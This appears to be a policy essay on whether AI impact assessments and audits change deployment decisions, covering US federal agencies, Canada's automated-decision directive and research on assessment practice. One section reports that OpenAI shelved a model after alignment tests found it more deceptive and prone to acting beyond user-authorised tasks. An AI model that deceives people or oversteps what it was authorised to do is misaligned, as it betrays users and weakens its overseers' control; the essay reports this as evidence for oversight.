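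Wisconsin has come closer to this. Its licensing department used AI to shorten the wait for the licences that nurses, contractors and others need to work. It issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, which added an estimated $54 million in wages. These figures measure something that matters to applicants, but they come from a simple comparison over time, so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to AI.

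Much of the data for better studies already exists, but different organisations hold different parts of it.

| What a study needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| Who used the system, how much, and which version | The developer or deployer |
| What the system told them or decided about them | The developer or deployer |
| What happened to them afterwards | Hospitals, schools, courts and benefit agencies |
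| What happened to similar people without the system | Public records and surveys, if they record AI use |
| Control over who gets the system first | The developer or deployer |

A chatbot company could withhold a new feature from 431,000 users, but it wouldn't learn which users later went to hospital. The health service has admission records but doesn't know which patients had the feature. An independent body could match the two sets of records and publish only the admission rate in each group, without reading any conversations. The company would have to agree to withhold the feature at random, or be required to, and there would have to be a lawful way to match accounts to patients. The result could show that the feature had caused extra admissions, even though individual patients might still be unable to prove in court that it had caused theirs.

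## Whether required assessments change decisions

Evidence of harm protects people only if someone then changes the system or stops using it. Supporters of mandatory impact assessments expect them to force such decisions before people get hurt, while critics expect them to produce mostly paperwork. A recent test is US memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to bring every high-impact system up to the required standard or stop using it.

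### The American deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared some of the answers with the agencies' published inventories.

| Agency | What it did | What remains unclear or undone |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others | Whether the four had failed an assessment |
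| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use | How many uses it stopped |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | Its other two listed no established appeal process |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short and that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and independent review as not done |
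| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact | Why the label changed |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update | Whether they complied at all |

The best evidence that the deadline had an effect comes from Veterans Affairs, which withdrew four uses, about 4% of the high-impact uses it had deployed. It either retired them or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the requirements did not apply. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted the withdrawals, but some of the four may have been little used or due to end anyway. The completed forms also don't show that the other 90 are safe.

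Relabelling is harder to interpret. An agency's compliance rate is

high-impact uses that meet the requirements ÷ uses that the agency labels high-impact

and the agency controls both numbers. If six of its ten high-impact uses comply, it can reach 100% by fixing the other four, by stopping them, or by deciding that they are not high-impact. The published rate is the same each time, but in the third case nothing need change for the people those four systems affect.

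The Energy Department's relabelled uses were Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot, two general-purpose tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Drafting emails with Copilot doesn't meet the memorandum's definition of high-impact, so the original label may have been a mistake. The laboratory might also have narrowed what staff could use the tools for, which would be an improvement. Or the department might have wanted to avoid the work required for high-impact uses. The department did not respond to FedScoop. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if agencies published a reason for each one.

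The agencies with no update include some whose systems matter most. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. An agency within the health department uses AI to help review Medicare and Medicaid claims. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. The deadline seems to have prompted action at agencies already inclined to comply, and the others faced no obvious penalty for silence.

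### Canada's missing denominator

Canada has required assessments since 2019 and makes departments publish them, so it should provide better evidence. Submissions started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only the Treasury Board, which oversees the rules, had submitted an assessment, and it had submitted just one.

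By April 2024, 18 assessments had been published. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* compared this number with a database of 303 automated tools, which Joanna Redden of Western University had spent two years compiling from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. Federal agencies used 95% of the tools, or about 288, which is about 16 for every published assessment.

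The Canadian government replied that many of these tools don't need an assessment, such as the AI its food inspection agency uses to track invasive plants and insects. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the requirement to systems that fully or partly automate an administrative decision and that departments developed or bought after April 2020.

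That is a fair reply, but it leaves the compliance rate unknown. With 18 assessments, the rate would be 72% if the directive covered 25 of the 288 tools, but 18% if it covered 100. The government seems to have lacked this information too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance, and that the Treasury Board publish a yearly summary. The government amended the directive after this review, in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework.

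In November 2025 the government also released a register of 409 AI systems at 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry. About 86% of the systems were for internal use, and 24.4% of the entries did not specify the system's data. Few entries explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. The researchers conclude that the register risks giving the public "visibility without contestability". They studied only the entries, so some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it there.

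The assessments vary in quality. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 of them, nearly half from the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, a Treasury Board official who helped oversee the process, told Kaye that the assessments had improved. IT departments often carried out the early ones, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff may be poorly equipped to judge effects on human rights. Government departments can ask his team for help but don't have to.

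Publication has been somewhat useful to lawyers. William Tao, who represents immigrants and refugees, was surprised to find an analysis by gender and age published alongside the assessment of a tool for youth work permits. It helped him and other lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the software categorises applicants. They had previously had little success requesting such documents.

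Applicants seem to benefit less. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, and an outside peer review, with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasise safeguards and limited effects, while the applicants tried to work out the criteria by comparing their cases with other people's. Long, uncertain waits also harmed applicants in ways the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post on Reddit may be more frustrated than most, and they can't know whether the software caused a particular delay. But the study is good evidence that publishing an assessment doesn't by itself help people understand decisions about them.

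There is little public evidence that an assessment has stopped a Canadian system. The Public Health Agency did end a project that searched social media for warning signs of suicide, but it cited factors such as cost and "methodologies". The evidence is skewed, though, because departments publish only the version of the assessment that they complete just before a system goes live. If a department completes an assessment at the design stage and then abandons the plan, the public may never hear about it. Outsiders would see the same 80 published assessments whether departments planned 80 systems and dropped none, or planned 100 and dropped 20 after the first assessment. Publishing the first version as well, including for abandoned systems, would reveal much more about whether assessments work.

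### Ottawa's automation plans

Prime Minister Mark Carney's government wants to use AI "at scale" while cutting 28,000 public service jobs by 2029. Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart criticised this plan in Policy Options magazine in April 2026. They describe a case in which a generative AI tool got a permanent residence applicant's job duties wrong, and the immigration department rejected her because her duties supposedly didn't match the experience she claimed.

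The department rates AI that summarises documents as low risk and AI that informs decision-makers as medium risk. It says its summarising tools do not reject applications or recommend rejection. Tusikov and Haggart object that an officer who relies on a false summary can still make the wrong decision. This is a strong objection to any rule that classifies systems by their official purpose, because a tool that formally makes no decisions can still affect thousands of them.

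They also argue that human review will become less effective as the workforce shrinks, because the remaining staff will have less time to check the software's output. Canada's directive relies on human review for riskier systems. Departments have to reassess a system when its functions or scope change, but cutting reviewers may change neither, so a department might not reconsider the risk until the next scheduled review.

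The Quebec example is less convincing as evidence about AI. In 2025 the province began overhauling social assistance, using algorithms to help determine eligibility. One man killed himself after staff wrongly told him he was ineligible. But the province had also stopped assigning each applicant a single caseworker, which may have contributed more to the error than the algorithms did. The federal directive also doesn't cover provincial systems.

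### Why companies may comply on paper

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst examined how companies would respond to a duty to assess their systems. The duty is meant to make developers think about harm while a design is still easy to change, and to leave a record that the public and lawmakers can learn from. Companies have to do much of the work because they have the information and expertise. Managers then interpret the duty according to the company's priorities, and if they only want to satisfy the law, they can produce the document without rethinking the product. Selbst therefore expects assessments to improve design only in organisations that feel a social obligation to do them well.

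Even so, Selbst thinks the record can make the requirement worthwhile whatever a company's motives. Lawmakers still don't know in detail which design choices make one hiring program more biased than another, so strict rules written now would be partly guesswork. Selbst accepts that assessments won't be enough in the long run, and that dangerous uses such as facial recognition may need tougher rules now. Legislators may also get only one chance to act, and could waste it on a weak law.

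This defence depends on the right people seeing the record. Canada publishes its assessments, but US agencies don't have to, so American lawmakers will learn less from them. Companies also have a reason to leave out their most useful findings if an injured person's lawyer might read them later. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) add in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that accountability requires an outside body that can evaluate the assessment and demand changes. Without such a body, a company can describe a harm accurately in its assessment and still not fix it.

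Experience with older kinds of assessment partly supports the sceptics. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, found that governments carry out plenty of assessments, but that many are "limited at best" or missing for the policies that need them most. It also warns that much of the research is old and that academics find it easier to criticise than to praise, so assessments may be somewhat better than the research suggests.

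### What practitioners found difficult

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) examines a large audio-streaming platform that introduced its own requirements for algorithms in 2021, partly to prepare for future laws. It draws on 107 assessments and interviews with eight employees. The platform's teams identified harms such as recommending only popular musicians, which can deprive lesser-known ones of income, and wrongly cancelling the subscriptions of genuine users.

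The process led teams to improve recommendations and search, reduce the data they used, and add safeguards against unintentionally promoting content. However, the researchers had helped conduct the assessments and had no comparison group, so some of these improvements might have happened anyway.

Many teams also struggled to act on what they found. Some had inherited old systems they didn't fully understand, or relied on data from another team whose priorities they couldn't influence. Others lacked the time and engineers to run the recommended tests, and the work competed with other commitments until the company made it an official priority. Teams also lacked adequate measures of harm, baselines for comparison, and thresholds for action. The missing thresholds seem especially important, because without them a team can honestly record a disparity and still have no agreed reason to delay a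 release.

Outside assessors could supply some of the missing time and expertise, and would have less reason to overlook bad news. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process that examines how an organisation builds and uses a system as well as the results. The assessor establishes who is responsible for each stage, interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the affected communities, and rates the system against a list of best practices. The assessor then writes a report recommending improvements.

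The researchers tried this on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found problems particular to each system, which is promising. But they describe their evidence as early, and two trials can't show whether organisations with outside assessors make different decisions. They also present assurance as constructive and potentially voluntary, so an organisation could pay for a critical report and then ignore it.

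### A release that OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

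By this account, test results changed the decision. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it released the faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, but this time it had a standard and held back a model that did not meet it.

OpenAI withheld the model under its own standards, not because a law required it. The case shows that a developer can restrain itself, but not that a law would make a less willing developer do the same. OpenAI could also have lowered its standards without outsiders easily finding out. The decision did not delay OpenAI for long, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

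### Which features seem to matter

An assessment can stop a system only if somebody has the power to refuse it, but that power is not enough. The EPA could have suspended the high-impact use that fell short, and apparently did not. Amsterdam and OpenAI each refused a system that fell short of standards they had set for it. This is the most persuasive pattern in the evidence, though it rests on two organisations that may have been unusually cautious to begin with.

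The four withdrawals at Veterans Affairs are the main evidence that deadlines work, but five departments published no update, which suggests that deadlines have limits. Publishing assessments helps when someone can use what they reveal, as Tao did, but that falls short of changing a system. San José dropped its plan to detect lived-in vehicles after a newspaper article and before its assessment was complete, so the case is better evidence for the effect of publicity than for the effect of publishing assessments.

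Independent review has a mixed record. Rotterdam paused its welfare model after outside auditors warned of bias, but Amsterdam's model failed in its pilot after a consultancy and two oversight bodies had approved it.

All of this evidence is weak, because it consists of a few cases without comparison groups, and because the public tends not to hear about systems that a review stopped early. A government could cheaply gather better evidence by introducing outside review at randomly chosen agencies first. It would record every planned system at all agencies from the design stage, then compare how many systems the agencies with and without outside review changed or abandoned before the remaining agencies joined.
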